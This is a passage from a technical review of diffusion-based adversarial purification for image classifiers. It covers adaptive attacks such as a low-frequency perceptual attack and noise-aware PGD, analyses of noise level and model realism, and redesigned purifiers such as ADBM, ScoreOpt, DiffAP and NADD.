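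The equation also does not show how large $Q$ can become within 8/255. It would hold even for a purifier that ignored its input, with both sides equal to zero. It does not show that the score network is at fault either. With an exact score, the purifier would return only natural images, but an attacker could still make images of the wrong class more likely, or find images that the classifier mislabels. The proof does not establish that attackers target the diffusion model "rather than" the classifier, because the expectation they compute contains the classifier's gradient.

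Kassis and colleagues also argue that the theorem refutes DiffHammer's division of runs into vulnerable and non-vulnerable ones. An exact gradient gives the best direction for a small step, but following it can still lead to a compromise perturbation that fools few runs when a better one lies elsewhere. The gradient dilemma therefore remains possible, and the case against DiffPure depends on the measured accuracies.

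### The low-frequency attack

With a majority vote over 128 runs, DiffPure still classified nearly half of the images correctly. To defeat the vote, Kassis and colleagues adapted UnMarker, an attack that two of them had developed to remove watermarks from images. It makes low-frequency changes, which vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels, whereas ordinary attacks change each pixel separately and produce fine, grainy patterns.

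The attack passes the image through a chain of smoothing filters. Each filter replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels in a small window around it. The attacker learns separate weights for each pixel by gradient descent, whereas a normal blur uses the same weights everywhere. Neighbours of a very different colour count for less, which keeps edges sharp. For CIFAR-10, the chain has four filters, with windows of 5, 7, 5 and 3 pixels on a side.

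The attacker also learns a direct change $\delta$ to the pixels, which the filters then smooth. Writing $F_\theta$ for the chain of filters with weights $\theta$, the attack minimises

$$\ell\big(g(f(F_\theta(x+\delta))),\, y\big) \;+\; c\,\max\big\{\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x,\, F_\theta(x+\delta)\big) - 0.05,\; 0\big\}.$$

The first term is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, averaged over many purifications. LPIPS measures the perceptual distance between two images by comparing a trained image network's internal responses to them. When this distance is below 0.05, the second term is zero and the attack optimises only for misclassification. Above 0.05, a very large constant $c$ ($10^8$ for CIFAR-10) pushes the image back towards the limit, and the attack discards any result that still exceeds it.

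Under majority voting, with 128 runs on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, almost nothing survived:

| Purifier | Data | Classifiers tested | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2.73% and 3.13% |
| GDMP | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.00% and 0.39% |
| DiffPure | ImageNet | 3 | 0.00% for all three |
| GDMP | ImageNet | 3 | 0.00% to 0.39% |

An adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, apparently with DiffPure in front of it, kept 0.78%.

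The low-frequency attack may change a pixel by more than 8/255 if the change stays within the perceptual limit, so the 3.13% can't be compared with the 39.45% or 47.72% above, or with the scores of adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. Kassis and colleagues attribute the attack's success to two properties of smooth changes: they can be larger, and they are more resistant to the purifier's noise. The Gaussian calculation for DiffPure supports the second reason. An ideal purifier lets through most of a perturbation along directions in which natural images vary a lot, and natural photographs vary far more in their broad patches of light and colour than in their fine detail. An attack limited to both smooth patterns and 8/255 would show how much each reason contributes, but their experiments don't include one.

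They defend the perceptual limit on three grounds. Attacks without a norm budget are an accepted test of purifiers, since Nie and colleagues themselves used one, the spatial attack StAdv, on DiffPure. Earlier work on watermark removal and image matching had used the threshold of 0.05 and found the changes stayed inconspicuous. Finally, the paper prints sample images, including some on which AutoAttack had failed. StAdv could also defeat the majority vote, but they rejected it as an alternative because it visibly distorted ImageNet photographs.

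The precedent is a good argument. Nie and colleagues had presented DiffPure as a defence against kinds of attack it was not trained on, and a smooth perturbation is one of those. The claim that the threshold "guarantees" imperceptibility is weaker. LPIPS is a neural network, and the attack optimises against it directly, so the attack may find changes that LPIPS scores as small but a person would notice. A threshold that worked for watermark removal doesn't rule that out. Kassis and colleagues did not run a study with human viewers because they considered it too expensive. They encourage others to repeat the attack with different perceptual measures.

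At least one other group has since run the attack. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a new diffusion purifier, reports that the attack reduced both one-step denoising and a version of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10. This supports the original finding for standard purifiers, although the test used only 64 images, in three trials. The new purifier and a related one, AAOpt, kept substantially more accuracy. This result needs more caution because the developers were testing their own defence and averaged gradients over 20 runs, while Kassis and colleagues recommend at least 64 runs for accurate gradients.

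## What noise level, model fidelity and randomness each contribute

DiffPure kept some accuracy under every attack within the usual budgets. That accuracy could come from strong noise, from a diffusion model that accurately represents natural detail, or from random numbers the attacker can't predict. Most experiments change several of these at once, but a small example can vary noise and model quality separately.

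### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each input has two numbers. The first, $x_1$, is either +1 or −1, and its sign is the true class. The second, $x_2$, is independent of the class, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. The classifier wrongly uses both, predicting the class from the sign of the score $x_1 + 10x_2$. An attacker lowers $x_2$ by 0.2, which lowers the score by 2 and causes nearly every point of class +1 to be misclassified.

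The purifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to both numbers and then applies the ideal denoiser. For noisy values $z_1$ and $z_2$, that denoiser returns

$$\hat{x}_1 = \tanh\!\big(z_1/\sigma^2\big), \qquad \hat{x}_2 = \frac{0.0025}{0.0025+\sigma^2}\; z_2 .$$

The table gives the error rates for class +1.

| Purifier | Perturbation left | Errors on clean inputs | Errors under attack |
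|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| $\sigma = 0.05$ | 50% | 0.2% | 50% |
| $\sigma = 0.2$ | 6% | almost none | almost none |
| $\sigma = 1$ | 0.2% | 16% | 16% |
| $\sigma = 0.2$, wrong model | 50% | 17% | 50% |

At $\sigma = 0.05$ the remaining perturbation lowers the score by exactly 1, so the leftover noise makes either label equally likely. At $\sigma = 0.2$ the purifier removes 94% of the perturbation and the attack fails. At $\sigma = 1$ almost none of the perturbation remains, but in about 16% of runs the noise pushes $x_1$ past zero and the denoiser returns the wrong class. *NADD* (2026) calls this a purification error and illustrates it with a similar pair of classes at +1 and −1.

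In the last row the model wrongly assigns $x_2$ a standard deviation of 0.2. At $\sigma = 0.2$ it multiplies $z_2$ by $0.04/(0.04+0.04)$, or one half, and the defence again fails about half the time. Errors on clean inputs also rise, because the model keeps half of the noise that the purifier added. Doubling $\sigma$ to 0.4 reduces the attack's success rate only to about 23% of runs.

Unlike the example, real images have no single coordinate that is safe to delete, and the variation that separates classes overlaps in size with the variation that doesn't. The model's mistake in the example is one wrong number, the same for every input, whereas a trained network makes different errors on different inputs, and an attacker can search for the worst ones. The example's denoiser also responds to $x_2$ in the same way whatever the noise, so the attacker always pushes in the same direction and gains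 nothing from knowing the noise. In a real network the response depends on the noise, so randomness can hinder the attack.

### Noise level

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim varied the number of noising steps on CIFAR-10 from 30 to 300 out of 1,000, which raised the variance of the noise from 0.012 to 0.606. They used five denoising steps in both the defence and the attack, which was PGD with EOT at 8/255.

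As the number of steps increased, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose up to 200 steps and then fell. Robust accuracy was 44.77% at 100 steps and 50.43% at 200 with random DDPM sampling, and 37.15% and 51.29% with deterministic DDIM sampling. The fresh noise in DDPM's reverse steps therefore added more than seven points at 100 steps but gave no measurable gain at 200.

This peak is at twice the noise level that Nie and colleagues chose for DiffPure. Their weaker attack may explain the difference. When an attack misses most adversarial examples, measured robust accuracy stays close to clean accuracy, which only falls as noise increases, so robust accuracy appears to peak at too low a noise level. Even at 200 steps, the noise doesn't hide a perturbation of the full 8/255. Along its own direction, the perturbation is about five times the noise's standard deviation, compared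 with ten times at 100 steps.

Kang and colleagues also found that a moderate noise level works best. They attribute the poor results at low levels partly to the shorter denoising process, which makes gradients easier for the attacker to compute. Results across noise levels are therefore ambiguous, because a longer process may remove more of the perturbation or may only weaken the attack.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, repeated the sweep with an attacker who knew every random number the purifier would use, which removed one source of ambiguity. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The "reverse only" purifier skips the forward noise and runs the denoising steps directly on the input.

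| Noising steps | 10 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full process | 0.1% | 8.6% | 23.7% | 35.3% | 39.5% | 40.2% |
| Reverse only | 0.6% | 18.5% | 34.9% | 43.0% | 46.5% | 42.6% |

Unpredictability can't explain the rise from 0.1% to about 40%, so the strength of purification matters in its own right. But Liu and Wei warn that gradients through the longest runs may be inaccurate.

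In the reverse-only results, the purifier did better without forward noise at every level shown, which casts some doubt on the idea that this noise protects by covering the perturbation. The network is set to remove noise that isn't there, so it probably smooths away real detail and much of the perturbation with it.

Averaging over repeated purifications can recover some of the clean accuracy lost to strong noise. At 200 steps, Lee and Kim averaged 40 purifications per image and gained 8.17 points of clean accuracy, while robust accuracy stayed about the same. In the two-dimensional example at $\sigma = 1$, a vote over many runs would likewise correct most of the 16% of errors, since each comes from an unlucky draw.

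Repeated purification, as in GDMP, also reduces clean accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, a second pass raised Lee and Kim's robust accuracy from 19.84% to 25.00% and lowered clean accuracy from 64.80% to 59.06%. The theory in *LoRID* (2024) suggests that several loops through the early, low-noise steps cause less purification error than one long run with the same effective number of steps.

### Purified images end up further from the original

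Liu and Wei found that purification moves adversarial images further from the clean ones, contrary to the usual account. On CIFAR-10, the average l2 distance to the clean image rose from 1.08 to 3.65 with the full process, and from 1.15 to 3.08 with the reverse steps alone. The result held for several attacks, for DDIM sampling and for ImageNet.

This differs from APE-GAN, which an attacker could make enlarge the perturbation. Here the attack hardly affects the distance. Images with harmless random noise of up to 8/255 also ended 3.60 from the original. Most of the distance comes from the new detail that the diffusion model draws. Purification reduced the distance only when the starting noise was much larger. For random noise of up to 32/255 per value, it fell slightly, from 4.02 to 3.82. (One table labels this noise 16/255, but the measured distances fit 32/255.)

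To find out how much of the output depends on the input and how much on the random numbers, Liu and Wei split the variance of the purified image $f(x,\xi)$, where $\xi$ stands for all the random numbers in one run:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f] = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\, f(x,\xi)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\xi\big[\mathbb{E}_x\, f(x,\xi)\big].$$

The first term measures the effect of perturbing the image while the noise is held fixed, and the second measures the effect of the noise. The experiment used 50 images, each with 50 random perturbations within 8/255, and purified every perturbed version with 50 sets of random numbers. The second term was about 170 times as large as the first.

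With the noise fixed, purification pulled the perturbed versions of an image together, and their average distance from their centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24. When the noise varied and the image didn't, the outputs spread out to 3.28. Each noise sample therefore moves the whole neighbourhood of an image to a different small cluster elsewhere. The classifier can still be right if these clusters lie well inside the correct class.

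### Attacks that know the noise

An attacker who doesn't know the random numbers has to find a perturbation that works across many possible clusters. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, argue that most of the measured robustness comes from this difficulty. They attacked a DDPM purifier at 100 noising steps, varying which parts of the noise the attacker knew in advance.

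| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Forward noise only | 45.41% |
| Reverse noise only | 35.25% |
| All of it | 16.80% |

The defence loses 2 points when the attacker knows one source of noise, 12 when the attacker knows the other, and 30 when the attacker knows both. The combined loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses because either source alone preserves much of the unpredictability. A DDIM purifier, whose only randomness is the forward noise, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise.

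Liu and colleagues also plotted the classification loss along different directions. It rose steeply in the direction computed with the noise known and much more gently in the direction that EOT finds. Adversarial training, by contrast, makes the loss fairly flat in every direction. Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers mainly evade the most damaging direction and remove perturbations only weakly.

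Liu and Wei independently reached a similar result. Accuracy was 23.7% when they fixed the noise during both attack and test, and 59.3% when they varied it and used EOT. Perturbations made for one set of random numbers hardly worked with another, leaving accuracy at 77.4%, and the perturbations for two sets had a correlation of only 0.08. On ImageNet, fixing the noise lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 29.5%, although those attacks used BPDA, which is weak against diffusion purifiers.

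Both groups' accuracy figures are upper bounds, and Liu and Wei's are probably looser. Their PGD took 40 steps of one thirtieth of the budget each, so a pixel value that started at one end of the allowed range couldn't reach the other end. Liu and colleagues took 20 steps of a quarter of the budget each and measured lower accuracy on the same type of purifier, both with unknown noise (47.27% against 59.3%) and with known noise (16.80% against 23.7%).

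Their longer attacks, with 200 steps and 20 purifications per gradient, further lowered the scores for unknown noise, to 41.02% for the DDPM purifier and from 55.96% to 48.93% for DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues compared the 48.05% they obtained with corrected gradients to an earlier 62.11%, which matches this group's result for a fine-tuned version of DiffPure. On the ordinary version, the longer attack had already come within one percentage point of 48.05%.

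### Whether knowing the noise is a fair test

Liu and colleagues say their test is realistic if the attacker knows the seed of the random number generator. A competent defender can keep the seed hidden, and Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep fresh random numbers secret. The attacker normally has to submit the image before the purifier draws its noise. For such a system, 16.80% is not the robust accuracy, and it is weak evidence of what a real attacker could achieve in one try.

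Liu and Wei defend the test on different grounds. They regard EOT as a transfer attack, because it computes gradients for one set of random numbers and the defence uses another, and they argue that these poor gradients make its result overstate robustness. EOT is weaker than an attack that knows the noise, but an attacker without that knowledge should target the average loss, as EOT does. Part of the gap between the two attacks may be real protection, because there may be no single perturbation that works well against most draws.

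An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this. They limited the purifier to 128 possible sets of random numbers, gave the attacker all of them, and averaged the gradient over all 128, which left no sampling error. A single step along this average still raised the loss much less than a step tailored to one known set, so a noisy gradient estimate isn't the only problem. The experiment tested only one step on 128 images, and a longer search might still find a perturbation that works against most sets.

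The known-noise test is the right one for a purifier without secret randomness. If a defender followed Lucas and colleagues' advice to avoid randomness and always used the same noise in a standard DDPM purifier at 100 steps, a white-box attacker would know that noise, and accuracy would be at most about 17%. The test also shows that, at this noise level, purification alone raises the classifier's robust accuracy from zero to about 17%, and unpredictability adds another 30 points when the attacker has one try.

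The split probably changes with the noise level. At 200 steps, accuracy was 39.5% with known noise (Liu and Wei) and 50.43% with unknown noise (Lee and Kim). This 11-point gap is only a rough indication that randomness matters less when purification is stronger, because the two experiments used different networks and attacks.

### More realistic reconstructions

The quality of the generative model is harder to vary than the noise. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, found a way to do it with image compressors, which they used as purifiers on ImageNet. A learned compressor encodes an image in few bits and rebuilds it, and its training minimises

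$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{D} - \beta\,\mathcal{R}.$$

The first term counts the bits. The distortion $\mathcal{D}$ is the average distance between each image and its own reconstruction. The realism $\mathcal{R}$ measures how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural images as a group. If a compressor discards the exact details of a tree's leaves, it can leave a green blur or fill in plausible new leaves. The new leaves look more realistic than the blur, even if their pixels are no closer to the original.

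One of their compressors, CRDR, has an adjustable $\beta$, so a single trained model can produce reconstructions that vary in realism. CRDR is also deterministic, which removes randomness from the comparison. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 images after 400 steps of white-box PGD.

| CRDR setting | Clean images | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low realism | 46.14% | 19.60% | 7.68% | 1.52% | 0.26% |
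| High realism | 62.02% | 36.92% | 19.22% | 6.46% | 1.30% |

Part of the gain comes from better accuracy on clean images, since the classifier handles realistic pictures better than blurred ones. That can't explain all of it, because at 4/255 the high-realism version also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy than the low-realism version did (31% versus 17%). A second adjustable compressor showed the same pattern under a shorter attack, with robust accuracy rising from 26.68% to 39.00%.

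When Räber and colleagues varied realism and distortion, robust accuracy kept rising with realism over the range they tested. But it was highest at a particular level of distortion, as it is with noise in a diffusion purifier, and that level rose with realism. This matches the two-dimensional example, in which a good model made strong purification workable.

The evaluation checked for gradient masking. A compressor called Hyperprior had seemed almost immune to white-box PGD, with 78.84% accuracy at 4/255. Replacing its gradients with random numbers gave a similar result, but BPDA with a trained substitute network reduced accuracy to 0.98%. CRDR's true gradients were much more useful to the attacker, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the attack budget grew.

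CRDR still shows some gradient masking. Its loss surface was about six times as rough as the bare classifier's at both realism settings. At 8/255, the best ten-step attack on the high-realism version used gradients from a lower-realism setting, which reduced accuracy from 24.32% to 21.18%. The low-realism version didn't have this weakness. Realism may therefore obscure the gradients slightly, contrary to the paper's conclusion, but a three-point effect is too small to explain the gap between the settings.

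Attack length matters more for the paper's claim that CRDR is about as robust as diffusion purifiers. That comparison uses CRDR's score of 35.88% after ten PGD steps, which fell to about 19% after 400 steps. CRDR also reduced the robust accuracy of all eleven adversarially trained classifiers tested, by four to six points at 4/255. The paper didn't test compressors based on diffusion models, which produce the most realistic images.

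### Changing the diffusion model

The standard measure of a diffusion model's quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It compares the features that a trained image network extracts from a set of generated images and a set of real ones. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

Diffusion models that generate better images tend to make better purifiers. Liu and colleagues tested three of them with the same classifier. Robust accuracy was 47.27% with the original DDPM, 55.96% with the larger DDPM++ that DiffPure uses, and 62.50% with EDM, a later design. But the models also differ in architecture and sampling method, so image quality may not be the cause.

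However, a model can become a better purifier while becoming a worse generator if its training includes adversarial images. Liu and colleagues tested this within the same DDPM architecture. Fine-tuning on clean images raised FID slightly, from 3.196 to 3.500, and left robust accuracy unchanged at 47.27%. Fine-tuning on images with adversarial perturbations made generation clearly worse, with an FID of 5.190, but raised robust accuracy to 51.46%.

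The same network also purifies worse when the sampler approximates the reverse process more coarsely. Cutting the number of reverse steps from 100 to five lowered the clean accuracy of Liu and colleagues' DDPM purifier from 85.94% to 49.51%, and its robust accuracy from 47.27% to 21.78%. Fewer steps also mean fewer draws of fresh noise, so lost randomness may explain part of the fall in robust accuracy, but it can't explain why clean accuracy nearly halved.

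*Purify++* (2023) argues that DiffPure's noising process, which shrinks the image as it adds noise, is a poor choice. On MNIST, an alternative that only adds noise was more robust at nearly every noise level, and its best result was also better than DiffPure's. The two processes are equivalent in theory, since dividing DiffPure's noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ gives the alternative's, with noise of standard deviation $\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$. A real difference would have to come from how well each network learnt its task and how the sampler's steps were chosen.

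### Accurate on average, weak on chosen inputs

The FID, the realism term and the denoising loss are all averages over ordinary images, so a model could score perfectly on them and still handle adversarial images badly. A purifier that turned an attacked image of a cat into a flawless photograph of a dog would satisfy Räber and colleagues' definition of perfect realism as well as one that restored the cat. Yet they describe perfect realism as an ideal defence that would eliminate adversarial perturbations.

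Liu and Wei measured how large the difference between average and chosen inputs is. With the noise fixed, they divided the distance between two purified images by the distance between the same images before purification:

$$\frac{\|f_\xi(x)-f_\xi(x_0)\|}{\|x-x_0\|},$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image and $x$ the perturbed one. A value of 0.2 means that purification shrank the perturbation to a fifth of its length. The table gives the averages for random perturbations and for those found by PGD, at 100 noising steps.

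| Purifier | Random perturbation | PGD, label stays correct | PGD, label changes | Robust accuracy, noise known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 23.7% |
| Reverse only | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10.9% |

The DDPM purifier removes more than three quarters of a random perturbation's length but almost none of a successful adversarial one's. The singular values of its Jacobian, which measure how much it stretches or shrinks a perturbation along different directions, explain the difference. More than 90% of them were below 0.25, but 1.3%, or about 40 of the 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, were above 1. A random perturbation has little of its length in those 40 or so directions, but an attacker can concentrate a perturbation in them.

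An ideal denoiser is also very sensitive to its input where two clean images are about equally likely, so a large factor isn't necessarily an error by the network. In the two-dimensional example, the slope of $\tanh(z_1/\sigma^2)$ at zero is $1/\sigma^2$, or 25 at $\sigma = 0.2$. A better model would remove the network's errors but would still have this sensitivity.

Liu and Wei propose the shrinkage of random perturbations as a quick indicator of robustness, because it needs no gradients. Across their purifiers and noise levels, the more a purifier shrank random perturbations, the higher its accuracy with known noise. They attribute this to purification reducing the attacker's effective budget. The table doesn't fit that explanation well, since DDIM shrank the PGD perturbations most and was the least robust. DDIM also brought the adversarial images as a group closest to the clean ones by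 FID. Robustness depends on whether the surviving part of a perturbation lies in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive, as Liao and colleagues found with their guided denoiser, and neither shrinkage nor FID measures that.

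## Purifiers redesigned to withstand adaptive attacks

Since 2023, developers have changed almost every part of DiffPure: what the diffusion model learns from, how it restores the image, how much noise the purifier adds and how much of that noise is fresh at each step. Most report much higher robust accuracy than DiffPure's, but they test with different attacks, ranging from PGD with exact gradients to BPDA. When other researchers re-tested one of these designs, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71% to 13%.

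### A common test

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) began *ADBM* by attacking DiffPure. They ran PGD for 200 steps at 8/255, using checkpointing to compute exact gradients and averaging them over 20 purifications at each step. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 45.83%, compared with the 71.29% that Nie and colleagues had reported and the 51.13% that Lee and Kim had measured. Doubling the purifications gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so more of either would probably not have helped the attacker much.

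AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD, even with exact gradients and the same 20 purifications. A faster version of DiffPure had 62.70% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD. Testing a randomized purifier only with AutoAttack could therefore overstate its accuracy by about 20 points.

Li and colleagues attacked 512 images three times and averaged the results, so their score estimates robustness to a single attack run. The papers on the other purifiers discussed here also averaged over repeated experiments. A worst-of-N score would be lower for all these purifiers.

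### ADBM: learning from noised adversarial images

DiffPure's diffusion model was trained only on noised clean images, but the noise added during purification doesn't fully hide an adversarial perturbation. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model to recover clean images from noised adversarial ones, and called the result an adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM).

Let $x$ be a clean image, $\delta$ an adversarial perturbation and $T$ the noise level at which purification starts. ADBM's training images are

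$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon + b_t\,\delta, \qquad b_t = \frac{\alpha_T\,(1-\alpha_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(1-\alpha_T)}.$$

At $t = T$ the weight $b_t$ equals $\sqrt{\alpha_T}$, so the image contains the whole perturbation, just as a noised adversarial image does. The weight falls to zero as $t$ does. Li and colleagues chose the values in between so that $\delta$ cancels out of the formula for each reverse step, because $\delta$ is unknown during purification. As a result, ADBM works with the same samplers as any other diffusion model.

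The training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\,\varepsilon + \frac{b_t}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\,\delta \;-\; \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big\|^2 .$$

This is the ordinary diffusion loss except for $\delta$, which makes the network learn to predict everything in $x_t$ other than the clean image, including the perturbation.

Li and colleagues generate the perturbations by attacking the purifier and classifier together. For each training batch, they draw one noise sample and one noise level and hold them fixed. The diffusion network makes a one-step estimate of the clean image, a classifier with frozen parameters labels it, and three PGD steps adjust $\delta$ to raise the classification loss. The diffusion network then takes a training step on the result. Holding the noise fixed makes the attack effective without averaging over many runs. When they let the noise or the noise level vary during the attack,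 or left the classifier out of it, ADBM's average accuracy over three kinds of attack dropped from 53.5% to about 50%, close to DiffPure's 49.1%.

A theorem in the paper states that, for one-step purification, the expected squared distance between the purified and clean images is at most a constant times the training loss. Li and colleagues point out that this bound can go to zero, unlike Nie and colleagues' bound, which is never smaller than the perturbation. But the loss can't reach zero, because no network can recover the exact noise from a noisy photograph. The theorem also assumes that the loss is small for the given perturbation, and an attacker will look for a perturbation that makes it large.

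The loss shares a weakness with the first version of the guided denoiser, because it measures squared error without regard to direction. At 100 noising steps, a full 8/255 perturbation makes up only about 3% of the squared length of the network's target. The network can therefore miss much of the perturbation, including the part to which the classifier is most sensitive, with only a small increase in the loss.

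The table gives the CIFAR-10 results with a WideResNet-70-16 classifier. An l1 budget caps the total size of the changes to pixel values. Both purifiers used 100 noising steps and five deterministic denoising steps, and were tested with the 200-step PGD attack. The adversarially trained network was tested with AutoAttack, which suits deterministic defences.

| Defence | Clean images | l-infinity 8/255 | l1 12 | l2 1.0 |
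|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on l-infinity attacks (2023) | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The gain over DiffPure is modest, with standard deviations of about two points on each figure, but it also appears on other datasets. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy at 8/255 rose from 39.7% to 47.9%. On 100 classes of ImageNet at 4/255, it rose from 22.2% to 25.2%, while an adversarially trained network scored 50.3%.

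### What training on attacks gives up

DiffPure's main appeal was that nobody had to choose an attack in advance. ADBM gives up some of that advantage because it trains only on PGD perturbations of at most 8/255 per value. In the table, however, ADBM also beats DiffPure under the l1 and l2 budgets, which its training did not use.

These three budgets are fairly similar, however, since the attacker adds a pattern to the pixel values in each. Li and colleagues also tried other kinds of attack, including one that changes colours and two that use diffusion models to create adversarial images. ADBM scored 0.5 to 4.3 points higher than DiffPure on these. But the attackers had no knowledge of the purifier, so the results are weak evidence of how ADBM would fare against adaptive attacks of the same kinds. The low-frequency attack that defeated DiffPure's majority vote would be a harder test.

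ADBM also depends on a classifier during training. A purifier trained on perturbations made against one WideResNet protected a second almost as well as a purifier trained for that second network, with accuracies of 45.1% and 45.3% at 8/255. For a vision transformer, whose architecture is quite different, the transferred purifier gave 28.9% and the one trained for it 30.9%, compared with 25.0% for DiffPure. One purifier can therefore serve several classifiers, with some loss of accuracy. ADBM's gain probably survives a white-box test because its training attacks, unlike the guided denoiser's, pass through the purifier.

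### Score-based optimisation

Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, dropped the step-by-step reverse process. Their purifier, ScoreOpt, searches for a nearby image that the diffusion model considers probable, somewhat as PixelDefend did with PixelCNN. The objective is

$$\min_x\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\big\|D(x+\sigma_t\varepsilon;\,t) - x\big\|^2,$$

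where $D$ is the model's one-step denoiser. An image has a low value if the denoiser restores it accurately after noise has covered it. ScoreOpt starts from the input, draws a random noise level at each step and follows the gradient. About five steps are enough, each taking roughly twice as long as an ordinary denoising step.

Minimising this objective for too long moves the image towards a typical photograph of no particular class. Adding a penalty on the distance from the input prevented that but greatly lowered robust accuracy, presumably because the input contains the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues instead penalised the distance between the denoised versions of the two images,

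$$\big\|D(x+\sigma_t\varepsilon_1;\,t) - D(x_a+\sigma_t\varepsilon_2;\,t)\big\|^2,$$

where $x_a$ is the input. This keeps accuracy stable over many steps. It still pulls the result towards whatever part of the perturbation survives one denoising step.

The headline accuracy of 90.59% at 8/255 was measured using BPDA with EOT, which is weak against diffusion purifiers. Under PGD with EOT, the reported accuracies were 67.68% with WideResNet-28-10 and 71.48% with WideResNet-70-16. Those attacks approximated gradients by treating the purifier as a single denoising step.

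To justify the approximation, Zhang and colleagues compared it with exact gradients on a version of ScoreOpt that takes only one optimisation step. The attack succeeded on 50.98% of images either way. This shows that a one-step approximation works for a one-step purifier, but the full version takes several steps. Its higher accuracy could mean that more steps purify better or that the approximation gets worse. A spatial attack had a similarly small effect, lowering accuracy from 95.18% to 93.36%, which should have raised suspicion about the gradients.

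Li and colleagues also tested ScoreOpt, using 200 steps and 20 purifications per gradient. With the larger classifier, its accuracy was 13.28%, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure. They were promoting a rival purifier, and their copy of ScoreOpt scored 91.41% on clean images instead of 95.18%, so its settings may have differed from the original. Neither seems enough to explain a gap of 58 points.

One of the developers' own results also suggests that ScoreOpt adds little. An adversarially trained classifier scored 72.57% at 8/255 with ScoreOpt in front of it and 72.46% without it.

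### DiffAP: fresh noise at every step

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, replaced all the noise that a DDPM sampler would reuse at each step with fresh noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\; z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I),$$

where $\hat{x}_0$ is the network's current estimate of the clean image. The idea is that an attacker can't predict a path that starts afresh at every step. With so much randomness the image would lose its class, so at every second step their purifier, DiffAP, also pulls $\hat{x}_0$ towards the input.

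DiffAP uses all 1,000 noising steps, which leave almost nothing of the image, so nearly all the information about the original that reaches the classifier must come from the guidance. It scored 95.90% on clean images, about as well as the classifier alone. Guidance that preserves an image this well could easily preserve the perturbation too, as it did in GDMP.

DiffAP's reported accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 91.02% with 100 denoising steps and 92.77% with ten. The purifier was designed to be as random as possible, but the 200-step attack averaged each gradient over only five purifications, a quarter as many as Li and colleagues used. It computed those gradients through a surrogate with five denoising steps. Zhang, Dong and colleagues also found that measured robustness rose with the share of new noise. With so few purifications per gradient, measured robustness would rise even if the new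 noise only made the gradients less reliable.

Their own follow-up shows how fragile the first figures were. They had given the attacker's surrogate the same 1,000 noising steps as the defence. When they gave it 100 instead and changed nothing else, the attack became much stronger:

| Purifier | Surrogate with 1,000 noising steps | Surrogate with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GDMP | 80.27% | 45.12% |
| MimicDiffusion | 83.59% | 59.57% |
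| DiffAP, 100 denoising steps | 91.02% | 82.23% |
| DiffAP, 10 denoising steps | 92.77% | 83.98% |

A plausible reason is that gradients through nearly pure noise carry little information about the input. Even the figures in the right-hand column are far too high for the two older purifiers, judging by Kassis and colleagues' measurements with corrected gradients. DiffAP has had no comparable test, so its 82–84% is hard to treat as more than a loose upper bound.

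### NADD: much more noise, and a way back to the input

*NADD* describes a purifier that adds far more noise than DiffPure. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between −1 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 16, compared with 0.34 at DiffPure's usual setting after correcting for how much DiffPure shrinks the image. NADD's noise hides a perturbation of 8/255, which stands out by only about 0.2 standard deviations, but it also makes the photograph unrecognisable.

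A correction during the reverse process brings the content back. The purifier first sets a target $x_a + u$, which is the input plus a vector $u$ in a random direction. The length of $u$ is also random, between 0.75 and 1.0, so the target lies in a ring around the input. The intention is to stay close enough to preserve the class without returning to the adversarial image exactly. If $\tilde{x}_i$ is the result of an ordinary denoising step, the corrected image is

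$$\hat{x}_i = (1-w_i)\,\tilde{x}_i + w_i\,(x_a+u).$$

The paper writes this as a weighted mixture of two slopes, which is algebraically equivalent. Correction stops when the noise level falls to 0.585, so the last denoising steps run without it.

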